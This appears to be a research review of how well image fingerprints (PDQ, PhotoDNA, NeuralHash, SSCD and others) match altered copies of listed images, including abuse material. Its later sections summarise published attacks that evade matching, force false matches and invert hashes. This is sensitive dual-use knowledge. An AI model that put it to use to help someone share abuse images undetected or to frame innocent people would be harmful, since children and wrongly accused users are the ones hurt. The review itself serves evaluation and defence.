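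Near-copies were common in the product photographs because the marketplace sold the same artwork on cases for different phones, and the same ring with different stones. Of the 2,000 photographs that Kazempourradi and colleagues chose as unlisted images, 486 were near-copies of others in the collection by the team's rule. The main results exclude these. When the team put all the near-copies back and counted them as different products, detection rates fell sharply. At a threshold that allowed false matches for 1% of innocent queries, the rate fell from 76.2% to 21.3% for the challenge winner and from 49.5% to 21.4% for PDQ, leaving almost no difference between the two fingerprints.

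This happened because the threshold has to exclude the closest innocent images. A photograph of a ring with a different stone may look more like the listed photograph than a cropped copy of the listed photograph does. If many innocent images closely resemble listed ones, a threshold strict enough to reject them also rejects most altered copies.

A second check did not solve the problem. The team looked for matching local details, such as corners and small patterns, and tested whether they lined up between an upload and the stored original. With a fixed threshold for this test, the check removed about four in ten of DINOv2's false matches and lowered the detection rate by less than one percentage point. But when the team allowed the two-stage system as many false matches as DINOv2 alone, the system found no more altered copies than DINOv2 did. Most of the remaining false matches were near-copies,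 whose details do line up.

Different photographs of the same product caused much less trouble. The fingerprint that confused them most often did so in only 0.7% of cases. But when the queries were recoloured or slightly rearranged versions of a listed photograph, SSCD matched 139 of 216 and PDQ matched 31. These matches would be errors for a shop trying to identify one exact product, but not for one looking for reuse of the artwork.

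Near-copies also matter when matching against lists of harmful images, where the stakes are higher. Matching a near-copy is often useful there, because another frame from the same series of abuse pictures is probably illegal too. But it does harm when the near-copy is innocent. If the listed picture is a sexualised edit of an ordinary photograph, a fingerprint that tolerates the edit may also match the original, which the person in it may have posted themselves. A fingerprint that tolerates more editing produces more matches of both kinds, and only someone looking at the upload can tell them apart.

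The benchmark's detection rates and number of near-copies might well be different on a collection of abuse images. Its product photographs have plain white backgrounds and repeated designs, which make some matches easier and others harder than in everyday photographs. The difference between compression and geometric changes does not depend on these features, since it also appears in the Flickr photographs and, for PhotoDNA, in the cheerleader pictures. The authors work for a company that develops software for tracing where media came from, but the company did not develop any of the fingerprints they tested.

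Organisations that may lawfully hold the relevant images can measure these rates on their own collections with PHASER, an open-source framework released by McKeown, Aaby and Steyven (2024). It lets forensic specialists choose the hash, the alterations and the distance measure to test.

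## Do fingerprints still match after a generative model has altered the image?

A good learned fingerprint nearly always still matches when someone changes a small part of a picture, but it often fails when the changed part is large. When a model re-renders the whole picture, copy detectors that were not trained on such changes rarely find the original. This evidence comes from a handful of studies on harmless pictures, none of which tested PhotoDNA.

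### Edits to part of a picture

For the partial-edit test in their October 2026 benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues made 6,000 edited copies of 500 product photographs from their list of 98,985 entries. Each edit changed one region with some texture, covering between 1% and 25% of the picture. The team used six kinds of edit: pasting in a piece of another photograph, duplicating a piece of the same one, shifting the region's colours, covering it with a label carrying new text, and two forms of inpainting, which erases a region and fills the hole to suit its surroundings. One form of inpainting used a classical algorithm and the other a neural network. The team then compressed, shrank or lightly cropped three quarters of the copies and looked up all 6,000 in the full list.

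Only the neural inpainting is generative, and it produced about a sixth of the copies. It changed only part of each photograph, whereas editors that follow text instructions often redraw the whole image. The test therefore measures the effect of partial edits in general more than the effect of generative editing.

The table compares these copies with the 35 ordinary changes in the main benchmark. It includes the image code from ISCC, an open international standard for identifying content. Like pHash, this code records coarse wave patterns in a small greyscale version of the picture.

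| Fingerprint | Original ranked first after ordinary changes | Original ranked first after partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD, smaller version | 92.9% | 97.9% |
| DINOv2-S | 87.7% | 93.4% |
| PDQ | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| ISCC image code | 56% | 50.2% |

Three of the four fingerprints did better on the partial edits, probably because the ordinary changes included large crops, rotations and overlays.

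Much of PDQ's shortfall may come from the cropping rather than the edits. The team cropped a quarter of the copies, and PDQ failed to rank the original first for 25.4% of all copies. The copies it missed were not necessarily the cropped ones, but PDQ also did badly on crops in the main test.

### The right original can rank first and still not match

Every upload, even an innocent holiday photograph, has a closest entry on the list, so that entry counts as a match only if it passes the threshold.

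Suppose an edited copy has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with its original and 0.35 with the next closest entry. The original ranks first by a wide margin. If the threshold is 0.70, however, the system reports no match. The operator can't simply lower the threshold to 0.60, because some innocent uploads have a similarity above 0.60 with something on the list. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

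The benchmark set a threshold that allowed false matches for about 1% of innocent queries. SSCD's score passed it for 99% of copies with the smallest edits, which covered 1% of the picture, but for only 33% when the edit covered a quarter of the picture. At the same threshold, SSCD found 72.5% of copies with ordinary changes, so a large partial edit was considerably harder for it than the average ordinary change.

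The 33% might be higher for other kinds of pictures, but the benchmark doesn't test this. These product photographs have plain white backgrounds, and the software placed the edits on textured areas, so an edit covering a quarter of the frame could replace most of the product. In a photograph of a furnished room, the same edit would leave plenty of detail elsewhere.

A match also doesn't show that the picture is unaltered, since nearly all the copies with very small edits still matched. To find out what has changed, someone has to compare the upload with the stored original. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this by lining up the two pictures and marking the pixels that differed. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that had changed with the share of changed pixels that the method marked, and equals 1 for a perfect result. Given the correct original,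 the best method scored 0.75. The score fell to 0.73 when SSCD had to find the original first, and to 0.53 when PDQ did.

A platform that holds only hashes can't make this comparison. The team tried replacing the stored picture with PDQ codes for 64 tiles, but this scored just 0.04, because compression alone changed the tiles' codes.

### Re-rendering the whole picture

*Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, covers changes to the whole picture. The researchers gave diffusion models a photograph and a text prompt. Each model partly obscured the photograph with noise, then reconstructed it to match the prompt. The task was to find the original photograph in a large collection.

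The photographs came from the 2021 copy-detection challenge dataset. For the test, the researchers chose 5,000 originals from a collection of a million and used a language model to write a plausible prompt for each. Seven diffusion models each altered every original, producing 35,000 pictures. The researchers then used 19 existing networks, without further training, to rank the million photographs by similarity to each altered picture.

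All 19 methods did poorly. Across the seven diffusion models, SSCD ranked the right original first for an average of 12.5% of the altered pictures, DINOv2 for 2.9% and CLIP for 1.8%. AnyPattern, a copy detector designed for unfamiliar kinds of alteration, did best at 25.7%. Networks such as CLIP tended to return photographs of the same kind of subject, and a collection of a million contains many of these. The copy detectors had learned to ignore crops, flips and overlays, which change a picture very differently than a diffusion model does.

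SSCD's 12.5% is far below its 97.9% on partial edits. The two tests used different photographs, and this one used a collection ten times as large, which makes ranking harder, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Some of the altered pictures may have changed so much that a viewer would no longer call them versions of the original. The researchers did not sort the pictures by how much of the original remained, so some of the misses counted in the 12.5% may not be real failures. But a fingerprint trained for the task could identify the source of most of the altered pictures, so most of them retained enough information for a match.

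### Training on generated examples

The researchers built a training set from another 100,000 photographs. They wrote 20 prompts for each photograph and used one of the seven diffusion models to alter it according to each prompt, producing two million altered pictures. They then trained several fingerprints to place each altered picture close to its original and far from other photographs. The table shows how often the right original ranked first for the diffusion model used in training and, on average, for the other six.

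| Fingerprint | Model used in training | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on the pairs | 83.2% | 46.5% |
| Best existing method designed for unfamiliar sources | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| Compressed image codes, untrained | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| Compressed image codes with a trained transformation | 86.6% | 84.5% |

The ordinary network improved greatly, but its success fell by almost half when the pictures came from a different model than the one it was trained on. Each diffusion model gives its pictures a characteristic look, in texture and colour, for example. A simple classifier correctly identified which of the seven models had made a picture 95.9% of the time. A network trained on one model's output can learn to ignore that model's look without learning to ignore the others'. This is a practical problem because new models appear constantly and a platform can't know which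 one a user chose.

The researchers' own method starts from the latent, the compressed version of a picture on which many diffusion models work. Let E(o) be the latent of the original and E(g) the latent of the altered picture. The diffusion model adds random noise ε to E(o), with the weight ᾱ_t on the original setting how much of it remains. It then estimates the noise as ε_θ and removes that estimate. If the reconstruction happens in a single step, the difference between the two latents is

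E(g) − E(o) = √((1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t) · (ε − ε_θ)

The altered picture differs from the original only by the model's error in estimating the noise, multiplied by a factor that grows as more noise is added. The prompt affects the picture through this error. The method multiplies every latent by a matrix W, trained so that the results for an altered picture and its original, E(g)W and E(o)W, are close together while those for unrelated pictures stay apart. The search then compares these transformed latents.

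The experiment is better evidence for the method than the proof, although the paper describes the method as theoretically guaranteed. The proof assumes that the noise estimate is nearly right, which would make the two latents almost equal before any transformation. In practice, untransformed latents ranked the right original first less than half the time. The improvement to 86.6% came from training W, and the proof does not predict its size. The proof also doesn't cover some editors the researchers name, which follow instructions or use a picture as guidance instead of simply reconstructing a noised version of the source.

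The untransformed latents still did more than three times as well as SSCD, although nobody had trained them to find copies. A latent is a small grid that preserves the arrangement of the picture, so this result fits the idea that the coarse layout often survives partial noising. PDQ also records the coarse layout, so it might do better than SSCD on such pictures. But PDQ keeps only 256 bits, while these latents contain 4,096 numbers, and the researchers did not test PDQ or any other perceptual hash.

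The trained method is fast enough to search a long list: at the speed the researchers measured, a million comparisons would take about a twentieth of a millisecond. Blurring or compressing the altered pictures afterwards lowered its ranking score by less than four points. But every altered picture in the test had an original in the collection, and the researchers counted only how often that original ranked first. They did not set a threshold or measure false matches. The 84.5% can therefore be compared with SSCD's 97.9% for ranking partial edits, but not with SSCD's 33% for matching the largest ones. It is unknown how many re-rendered pictures the method would find at a threshold suitable for a hash list.

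### Look-alikes made from text

A diffusion model can also produce a picture very close to an existing one without receiving it as input. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models*, studied whether fingerprints can recognise these look-alikes. They collected real pictures from the web and found prompts by image-generator users that resembled the pictures' titles. They ran the prompts through a diffusion model and paired each result with the real picture. Ten trained people rated 40,000 pairs from 0 (no copying) to 5 (total copying). The raters were unsure about roughly 15% of the pairs and settled those by a vote.

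The team trained on 36,000 pairs and tested on 4,000. They measured the correlation between each fingerprint's similarity scores and the human ratings, where 100% would be a perfect correlation. SSCD reached 29.1% and DINOv2 39.0%. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that accepts both images and text, scored highest of the existing systems at 47.3%.

Wang and colleagues then trained a network that produces six vectors for each picture, one for each level of copying. Comparing two pictures' vectors level by level gives six scores, and the level with the highest score is the prediction. During training, the correct level had the highest target value and neighbouring levels had somewhat lower ones, because a pair rated 3 could easily have been rated 2 or 4. The best version reached a correlation of 56.3% with the human ratings, which is a clear improvement but explains only about a third of their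 variation (0.563² ≈ 0.32).

SSCD's low correlation with the human ratings is weak evidence that it would miss altered copies of known images, because none of these generated pictures was an edit of the real picture beside it. Many pairs show the same kind of subject in a similar style, and a copy detector is supposed to treat such pictures as different. The raters gave partial credit for these resemblances, so a detector that correctly rejected such pairs would have a lower correlation with the ratings.

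The trained network also has trouble distinguishing copying from resemblance. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) compared the network's ratings with a separate measure of how much visual material two pictures share. Among pairs with the top rating of 5, that measure ranged from 0.04 to 0.93. The study also built pairs with a known amount of overlap by copying patches from one picture into another. It concluded that whole-picture scores, including SSCD's, can detect a broad resemblance but less reliably measure how much was reused when only part of a picture has been copied.

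Plain images can also get high similarity scores by accident. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) generated images from 100,000 user-written prompts and used SSCD to look for copies among about 400 million training images. Some of the high scores came from simple textures in the generated images.

### Checking one suspected source

Jiang and colleagues' *EditTrack* method addresses the narrower question of whether a suspicious picture came from one particular original. It generates a prompt describing the difference between the two pictures, then applies that prompt to both with each candidate editor. If one of the editors made the suspicious picture from the original, that editor should turn the original into something similar to the suspicious picture, and should barely change the suspicious picture itself. A classifier makes the decision from six similarity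 measures, one of which is pHash.

The team tested 500 true pairs from five editors and 400 pairs with no such connection, including some difficult cases such as two frames from the same video. The method classified 98.3% of the 900 pairs correctly, missing 11 true pairs and wrongly linking four of the others. The best alternative tested, which relied on a watermark placed in the original beforehand, was right 79.8% of the time. The comparison did not include a copy detector such as SSCD, so it doesn't show how much the re-editing adds to an ordinary fingerprint.

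Four errors in 400 unconnected pairs is a false-match rate of 1%, which is low for an investigator with one suspected source. On a hash list of five million entries, the same rate would give 50,000 false matches per upload. Most pairs on a real list would be easier to tell apart than the difficult ones in the test, and the method made no errors on 200 of the 400 pairs. But 400 pairs are too few to show that the rate is anywhere near the one in ten million used in the benchmark. With five candidate editors, the method also needs ten new edits for every pair, so it could only be useful after something else had narrowed the list to a few possible sources.

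When the team left one editor out of the training, the method still detected 91% of its edits. To reach that rate, they loosened the decision rule until it wrongly linked about 10% of the unconnected pairs set aside for choosing the rule. Much of the apparent success with an unfamiliar editor therefore came from a looser rule that also produced more false links.

### How well do semantic features survive?

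The semantic features in a learned fingerprint describe what a picture shows and how it is arranged, rather than its exact pixels. A test of a watermark gives some indirect evidence about how well these features survive generative edits. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) proposes a way to mark generated pictures without altering any pixels. The generator makes several pictures for the same prompt. A network turns each one into a vector, and random planes reduce the vector to a code of a few bits. A secret key assigns a score to every possible code, and the system favours pictures whose codes have high scores. To check a picture later, the detector recomputes its code and looks up the score.

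The watermark survives an edit only if the picture's code stays the same or nearly the same, so the test shows whether a very short semantic fingerprint survives. Yossef and colleagues made 80 local edits with a generative editor. With an 8-bit code, the detector found the watermark in 70.0% of the edited pictures, and in 84.8% of those where it had found it before editing. But at this setting it also reports a watermark in about 20% of unmarked pictures, so it would have done so in about one in five edited pictures even if the edits had destroyed the watermark completely. With only 80 pictures, the 70% figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

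These results suggest that local generative edits often leave semantic features mostly intact, but they don't show that such a code could find a known image. An 8-bit code has only 256 possible values, so in a list of five million pictures, about 20,000 would share each value. Longer codes separate pictures better but change more easily. With a 12-bit code, the detector recognised more pictures before editing but still recognised only 74.6% of those afterwards, and more than a thousand pictures in a list of that size would still share each value.

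### What applies to deployed systems?

None of these tests include PhotoDNA, the fingerprint that matters most for detecting child sexual abuse material. Kazempourradi and colleagues excluded it because Microsoft licenses it only for child-safety use. They also excluded NeuralHash because the available copies came from Apple's devices and had no licence. The missing NeuralHash results matter less in practice because Apple abandoned its plan to use the system.

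PDQ's results can't substitute for missing PhotoDNA results, because the two fingerprints record different things. A small local edit should flip few of PDQ's bits. PhotoDNA measures edges block by block, so the same edit should mainly change the values for the blocks it touches, perhaps by a lot. When a model re-renders a picture, it may keep the light and dark areas in place but redraw many of the edges, which could harm PhotoDNA matching more than PDQ matching. This prediction is based on how the two algorithms work, and someone with access to PhotoDNA could test it.

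These studies provide direct evidence about PDQ only for partial edits, so they don't show how often it matches a picture that a diffusion model has completely re-rendered.

The studies used product photographs, artworks and ordinary pictures from the web, so their exact match rates will not carry over to abuse images, which differ in their subjects and backgrounds and often come in series of similar frames. The large differences between results are a safer guide for platforms. A fingerprint of the whole frame should match much more reliably after a small local edit than after a large one. An existing copy detector that recognises crops and compressed copies may not recognise re-rendered pictures. Training on generated examples can help a great deal, but a result from one generator is weak evidence of how well the detector will handle the next unless the developers have tested others too.

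The studies also do not show how well any fingerprint would match generatively edited images at the low false-match rates that a long list requires. The partial-edit test used a threshold suited to a list of fewer than 100,000 entries, and a list of several million would need a stricter one.

The origin-identification study used only models that reconstruct a partly noised photograph. Newer image editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext work differently, and it is not clear that a fingerprint trained on the older models' output would recognise their pictures.

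Researchers can repeat these tests with newer editors on harmless pictures, but testing on abuse images is much harder. Few organisations can lawfully hold the originals, and making altered versions for a test would mean creating new abuse imagery. A more acceptable option is to use altered versions that hotlines and police have already found, if someone can pair each with its original. But if investigators found those versions by matching fingerprints, the test would undercount misses.

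## What has research on deliberate attacks shown?

Researchers who know how a fingerprint works can usually defeat it. They have altered pictures so that matching systems miss them, made unrelated pictures match, and recovered rough images from stored fingerprints. Reported success rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, mostly because the studies differed in what the attacker knew about the system and how much visible change was allowed.

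### What the attacker wants and knows

Evasion means changing a known image so that it no longer matches. To force a false match, an attacker alters a harmless image until it matches one on the list. In an inversion attack, the attacker has only an image's code and tries to reconstruct the image from it. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) also describes a milder version, in which the attacker infers something about the image, such as what kind of object it shows.

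An attacker with no access to the system can only prepare a picture against a different fingerprinting algorithm and hope it also works on the target. An attacker with only query access can submit pictures and see the resulting codes or match decisions, but not how the system produces them. An attacker with full knowledge has the algorithm, including any neural network weights, and often the match threshold. Researchers call full knowledge "white-box" access and anything less "black-box", so two black-box results may assume quite different attackers.

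Attackers evade fingerprinting much more often when they have full knowledge of the system. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight learned fingerprints on three image collections before adding their own defence. Evasion succeeded an average of 98.6% of the time with full knowledge and 20.6% without it.

### Collisions without an attacker

Two different pictures can also get the same code by chance. A code of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so two random codes are equal with probability 1/2ⁿ. But a collection of N pictures contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and any of them could collide. The expected number of collisions is therefore about

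N² / (2 · 2ⁿ)

which gets close to 1 once N reaches roughly √(2ⁿ). This is the birthday bound. It takes its name from a familiar puzzle: 23 people are enough for a better than even chance that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs.

For NeuralHash's 96 bits, the bound is 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion pictures. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) found the first collision after hashing about 2¹⁶, or roughly 70,000, photographs of celebrities' faces. They didn't alter any pictures to cause it or need to know how NeuralHash works. In total, they hashed 202,599 face photographs, several blurred versions of the same photographs, and an equally large set of pictures without people. They looked at every collision to decide whether the pictures really differed, and resolved unclear cases in NeuralHash's favor.

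| Pictures | Unbalanced bits, out of 96 | First collision expected if bits were independent | First collision found | Pictures sharing a code with a different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without people | 0 | 245 trillion pictures | None | 0 |
| Faces | 30 | 12 trillion | 70,000 | 24 |
| Faces, lightly blurred | 39 | 2.4 trillion | 38,000 | 25 |
| Faces, heavily blurred | 61 | 18 billion | 3,100 | 588 |

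The birthday bound assumes that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of the others. The codes for pictures without people nearly met both conditions. In the codes for faces, 30 bits had the same value more than 65% of the time. If a bit is 1 with probability p, two codes agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². Two codes therefore have a 68% chance of agreeing on a bit that is 1 in 80% of codes, compared with 50% for a bit that is evenly split.

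Unbalanced bits explain only a small part of the result, lowering the expected figure from 280 trillion to 12 trillion. The rest comes from bits that change together. Portraits have much the same layout and differ from each other in fewer ways than kitchens and beaches do, so many of the 96 bits repeat information from other bits. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that NeuralHash produced as many collisions among faces as an ideal code of about 31 bits would.

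A false-match rate measured on varied photographs therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for pictures that are all of one kind. The 12 collisions among unblurred faces came from about 20 billion pairs, a rate of one in 1.7 billion. At that rate, if a list held five million similar portraits, about three in every thousand innocent portraits would match one of them. Real lists are more varied, so this figure shows only how far the risk could rise for people who upload many pictures of the same kind.

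Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a collection of 100 million face photographs, 5.5% would share a NeuralHash code with another picture in it. A platform would not wrongly flag 5.5% of uploads, though, because it compares them with its hash list rather than with each other.

PhotoDNA had the same trouble with faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested two thresholds that earlier research had recommended as free of false matches. Among the faces, they found one near-collision at the stricter threshold and 32 at the looser one. They found none among the pictures without people. The stricter threshold missed 24% of the near-identical pictures and the looser one 18%, but some of these were separate shots in very similar poses, which a system could reasonably treat as different.

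They conclude that PhotoDNA falls far short of a requirement that Microsoft, the US clearinghouse NCMEC and PhotoDNA's co-developer Hany Farid set in 2008: to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. The size of the shortfall depends on whether the requirement counts comparisons or images. One near-collision in 20 billion pairs is close to one in 50 billion comparisons, though a single event is too few for a precise rate. But the requirement refers to images, and each image is compared with the whole list. With five million portraits on the list, the same rate would give a false match for about one innocent portrait in 4,000.

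The face photographs are mostly frontal pictures of celebrities, and more than 70% of the people in them are white. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold abuse images to help test such images, but had received no positive reply by the time they submitted the paper. Apple reproduced all their NeuralHash results, and the PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use. They describe their NeuralHash collisions as the first natural ones, but Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) had already reported two pairs in ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. Collisions can also occur outside uniform collections, then, though none were found among the 202,599 pictures without people.

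### Forced false matches

Attackers can deliberately alter images to force false matches, called collisions, or to evade detection. Researchers forced collisions in NeuralHash soon after it became available in 2021. According to the review *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (2023), Struppek and colleagues then forced collisions, evaded detection and extracted information from hash codes in tests on 10,000 images. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues forced collisions in PhotoDNA and PDQ and evaded both. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (2026), Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues reported forcing collisions in pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash using only queries, but they tested only 30 pairs of images.

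Until 2026, outsiders could study PhotoDNA only by feeding it pictures and looking at the codes. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, published a mathematical description of a function that gives the same codes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. With this description, they made different pictures produce identical codes and made pictures match a chosen target, with success rates at or close to 100%. Earlier attacks had produced only near-collisions and needed far more computing. CyberInsider reported that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks affect the deployed version.

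The October 2026 benchmark suggests that fingerprints that perform well on ordinary edits can be vulnerable to deliberate attacks. With full knowledge of each fingerprint, Kazempourradi and colleagues tried to make unrelated pictures match chosen entries on their list of product photographs. Under one limit on visible change, they succeeded in all cases against the 2021 challenge winner, 97% against SSCD, 36% against the smaller DINOv2 network and 5% against CLIP. Against PDQ, they succeeded in only 6% of cases, even under a looser limit. The copy detectors' scores change smoothly as the pixels change, which helps them tolerate edits but also makes them easier to manipulate.

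Prokos and colleagues had already forced matches in PDQ, so its good result in the benchmark does not show that it is safe from them. The benchmark used simple attacks on 100 images per setting, so a more capable attacker could do better.

### How easy is evasion in practice?

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) reported that an attacker who could only query the system could alter more than 99.9% of images to evade detection while keeping their content recognisable. This figure covers PDQ, pHash and two simpler hashes, but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. The changes also varied from image to image, which suggests that a system could not simply learn to recognise the attack.

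The 2021 study also estimated that thresholds loose enough to make evasion harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day on a large messaging service. Some of the same researchers then evaded a leading learned copy detector in *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust to adversarial detection avoidance attacks* (Wong, Jain and colleagues, 2022). They estimated that the thresholds they attacked would falsely flag between 45 million and 900 million images a day. They equate 900 million with one image in five, which implies a total of about 4.5 billion images a day, so even the strictest threshold would wrongly flag one image in a hundred.

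Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion, finding PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash significantly robust to evasion. An earlier version, *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*, specifies that this holds for black-box attacks under realistic constraints. Madden and colleagues argue that previous studies paid too little attention to how much an attacker can distort the picture, how many queries the attacker can make, and how much the hash has to change.

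Each of these limits can change the result. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, which used the same set of images throughout, an attacker with full knowledge evaded PDQ for 22% of images under the tightest limit on visible change and 97% under the loosest. A study that permits more distortion can therefore report near-total success where a stricter one finds the hash fairly robust. How far the code must move depends on the operator's threshold, so a result at a strict threshold may not hold at a looser one.

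Madden and colleagues also attribute some of the robustness to random variation in the codes. Small changes to a picture change its code somewhat unpredictably, which presumably makes it harder for an attacker who can only query the system to learn from each attempt.

Attackers with full knowledge of the fingerprinting system don't face that difficulty. Deryck and colleagues report that they could reliably produce high-quality copies that look identical to the original but have PhotoDNA codes far from the original's. In the benchmark, attackers with full knowledge evaded every learned fingerprint for every image tested, under a tight limit on visible change. Results were mixed when attackers had no access to the system. Images altered to evade three learned fingerprints also evaded the 2021 challenge winner 10% of the time, but they never evaded PDQ.

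The 2024 result and the near-total success rates are compatible because they describe different attackers. The 2024 result, which is more favourable to the hashes, applies best to someone who can't run the hash privately and wants the altered copy to look perfect. But anyone can compute PDQ codes privately because Facebook published the algorithm, and leaked software has made the same possible for PhotoDNA, so limiting queries gives little protection for either hash. Someone who wants to share a forbidden picture may also accept some loss of quality. An operator should assume that a skilled and determined person can evade matching by either hash.

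### Generative edits do not have to target the hash

In the attacks above, someone uses information about a fingerprinting method to change its output while keeping the picture almost the same to a viewer. A generative editor changes what the viewer sees, and the fingerprint changes as a side effect, even if the user knows nothing about perceptual hashing.

Attack success rates therefore don't measure how often a fingerprint misses generative edits. A fingerprint that an attacker can always evade may still match most pictures in which a model has repainted a small region, as SSCD did in the partial-edit test. Re-rendering a picture can replace the features a fingerprint depends on, so even one that resists attacks well may miss the result. Keeping the algorithm or the threshold secret makes attacks harder but has no effect on edits made without using either.

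A defense against attacks may not protect against edits either. Sun and colleagues can prove that their defended system still matches an image after any sufficiently small change to its pixels, but the proof does not cover changes such as cropping or rotation. Their defense made some fingerprints harder to attack but less reliable after ordinary alterations.

### What can a code reveal about the picture?

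Organisations share hash lists partly because a hash is supposed to reveal nothing useful about the picture. Microsoft originally described PhotoDNA hashes as irreversible. The 2024 inversion study presented the first known attacks that reconstruct approximate pictures from PDQ and NeuralHash hashes, and its attacks also worked against PhotoDNA. Deryck and colleagues later used their mathematical description of PhotoDNA to recover rough shapes from its hashes.

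Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how much such a reconstruction reveals. They trained a network on the fingerprints of 100,000 product photographs, then used it to produce a thumbnail of each of 5,000 other photographs from its fingerprint alone. Thumbnails made from learned fingerprints had recognisable colours, layout and type of object. When the team used each thumbnail to search the 5,000 originals, the correct one came first in 1.9% of cases for CLIP, 1.7% for DINOv2 and 0.9% for SSCD. For PDQ it was 0.2%, still ten times the rate expected by chance.

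A PDQ code is only 32 bytes, far too small to store a photograph. The network fills in the rest from its training images, so a reconstruction can contain convincing detail that was never in the original, such as a face that belongs to no real person. This may partly explain why Madden and colleagues judged the deployed hashes robust to inversion while other researchers did not, since recovering a rough shape is a much lower standard of success than recovering an identifiable person. The product photographs also resembled the training images, which made them easier to reconstruct.

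Even a rough reconstruction matters for services that ask people to submit codes of their own intimate pictures. NCMEC's Take It Down, for example, shares the codes with partner platforms such as Facebook and OnlyFans. According to Royal Holloway, University of London, where lead author Sophie Hawkes was a doctoral researcher, the inversion study undermines the privacy assurances on such services' help pages. Sending a code still exposes much less than sending the picture, but services should protect the codes as sensitive data and stop promising that nobody can learn anything from them.

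Codes can also reveal a picture's category. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Struppek and colleagues could sort pictures into categories using their NeuralHash codes, with a success rate of up to 52% in some categories.

### Matching on servers and on phones

Most platforms match pictures on their own servers, so a user sees at most a blocked upload or a closed account, and repeated attempts leave a record. The platform can also keep the threshold and the list secret and check the picture in other ways. Matching remains useful under these conditions even if a skilled attacker can evade it, because it catches people who share known images without trying to disguise them.

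Client-side scanning gives attackers much more to work with, because the algorithm that computes the code has to be on the phone. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone, where it remained even after Apple had withdrawn its scanning plan. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that someone could tamper with the software on the device so that it sends a false code. Prokos and colleagues concluded that existing perceptual hashes are probably not robust enough for this setting. Designers have to assume that attackers have full knowledge of the algorithm, and in the published tests, attackers with that knowledge almost always evade detection.

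Keeping the algorithm secret is a weak defence, as PhotoDNA's leaked code and eventual mathematical description show. Secrecy also kept independent researchers from checking the accuracy figures that Microsoft's partners and the European Commission relied on. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel want both the designs and the test procedures made public. Keeping the list of codes secret is more useful, because an attacker who wants to force a false match needs a listed code to match. It does not help against evasion, since the person sharing a known image already has the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes another risk that a secret list does not prevent, in which someone alters a harmful picture before an organisation lists it so that its code also matches a chosen innocent picture.

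Apple's 2021 plan included **a second, independent hash**, which its servers would have used to recheck matching pictures and reject those altered to fool NeuralHash. The benchmark gives some support for this, because pictures made to evade three learned fingerprints had no effect on PDQ. But a second hash helps against only one kind of error at a time. Requiring both hashes to match makes false matches rarer, but an attacker can then escape by defeating either one. Evasion is harder if one match is enough, but more innocent pictures will match.

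Requiring several matches, about 30 in Apple's plan, protects people from isolated false matches. The collisions among faces cast some doubt on Apple's estimate of how rarely it would wrongly flag an account, because false matches may cluster in accounts that hold many similar pictures instead of occurring at random. A malicious sender could also supply many forced matches at once. The requirement also weakens detection, since the system would take no action against someone with 29 known images.

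**Human review** is the best protection against false accusations over harmless pictures. A reviewer who sees a holiday portrait can dismiss the match, whatever caused it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes such checks as important wherever the stakes are high. But review doesn't catch images that the matching system misses, and in an encrypted service it lets a stranger see a private picture when the system makes a false match.

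Reviewers also can't always tell from a picture who is responsible for it. In *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review, September 2026), Vera Wilde describes about 2,300 referrals that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to pursue in 2024. Criminals had hijacked social media accounts and posted abuse material from them. The automated systems had correctly detected the material, but a prosecutor had to read each referral to establish that the account holder had done nothing wrong.

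Supporters of client-side scanning argue that nothing else can find abuse images in end-to-end encrypted messages, which the service cannot read. In *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments*, the Internet Watch Foundation argues for checking pictures before upload and says this is compatible with privacy. Opponents reply that scanning a message before encryption defeats the purpose of encrypting it, and that governments could add political material to the list of images being searched for. The attack research also weakens the supporters' case, by showing that the people with most reason to avoid detection could do so while everyone else's pictures are scanned. A more robust hash would address this technical problem but not the opponents' other objections.

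The UK regulator Ofcom left client-side scanning out of the rules it finalised on 16 November 2026, saying the Online Safety Act gives it no power to regulate devices. Ofcom could still order a company to use accredited software to look for abuse images in private messages (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The accuracy standards for accreditation came into force in September, but Ofcom has not announced any accredited tool. By September, five rounds of EU negotiations had failed over whether the law may require providers to search private communications without suspicion.

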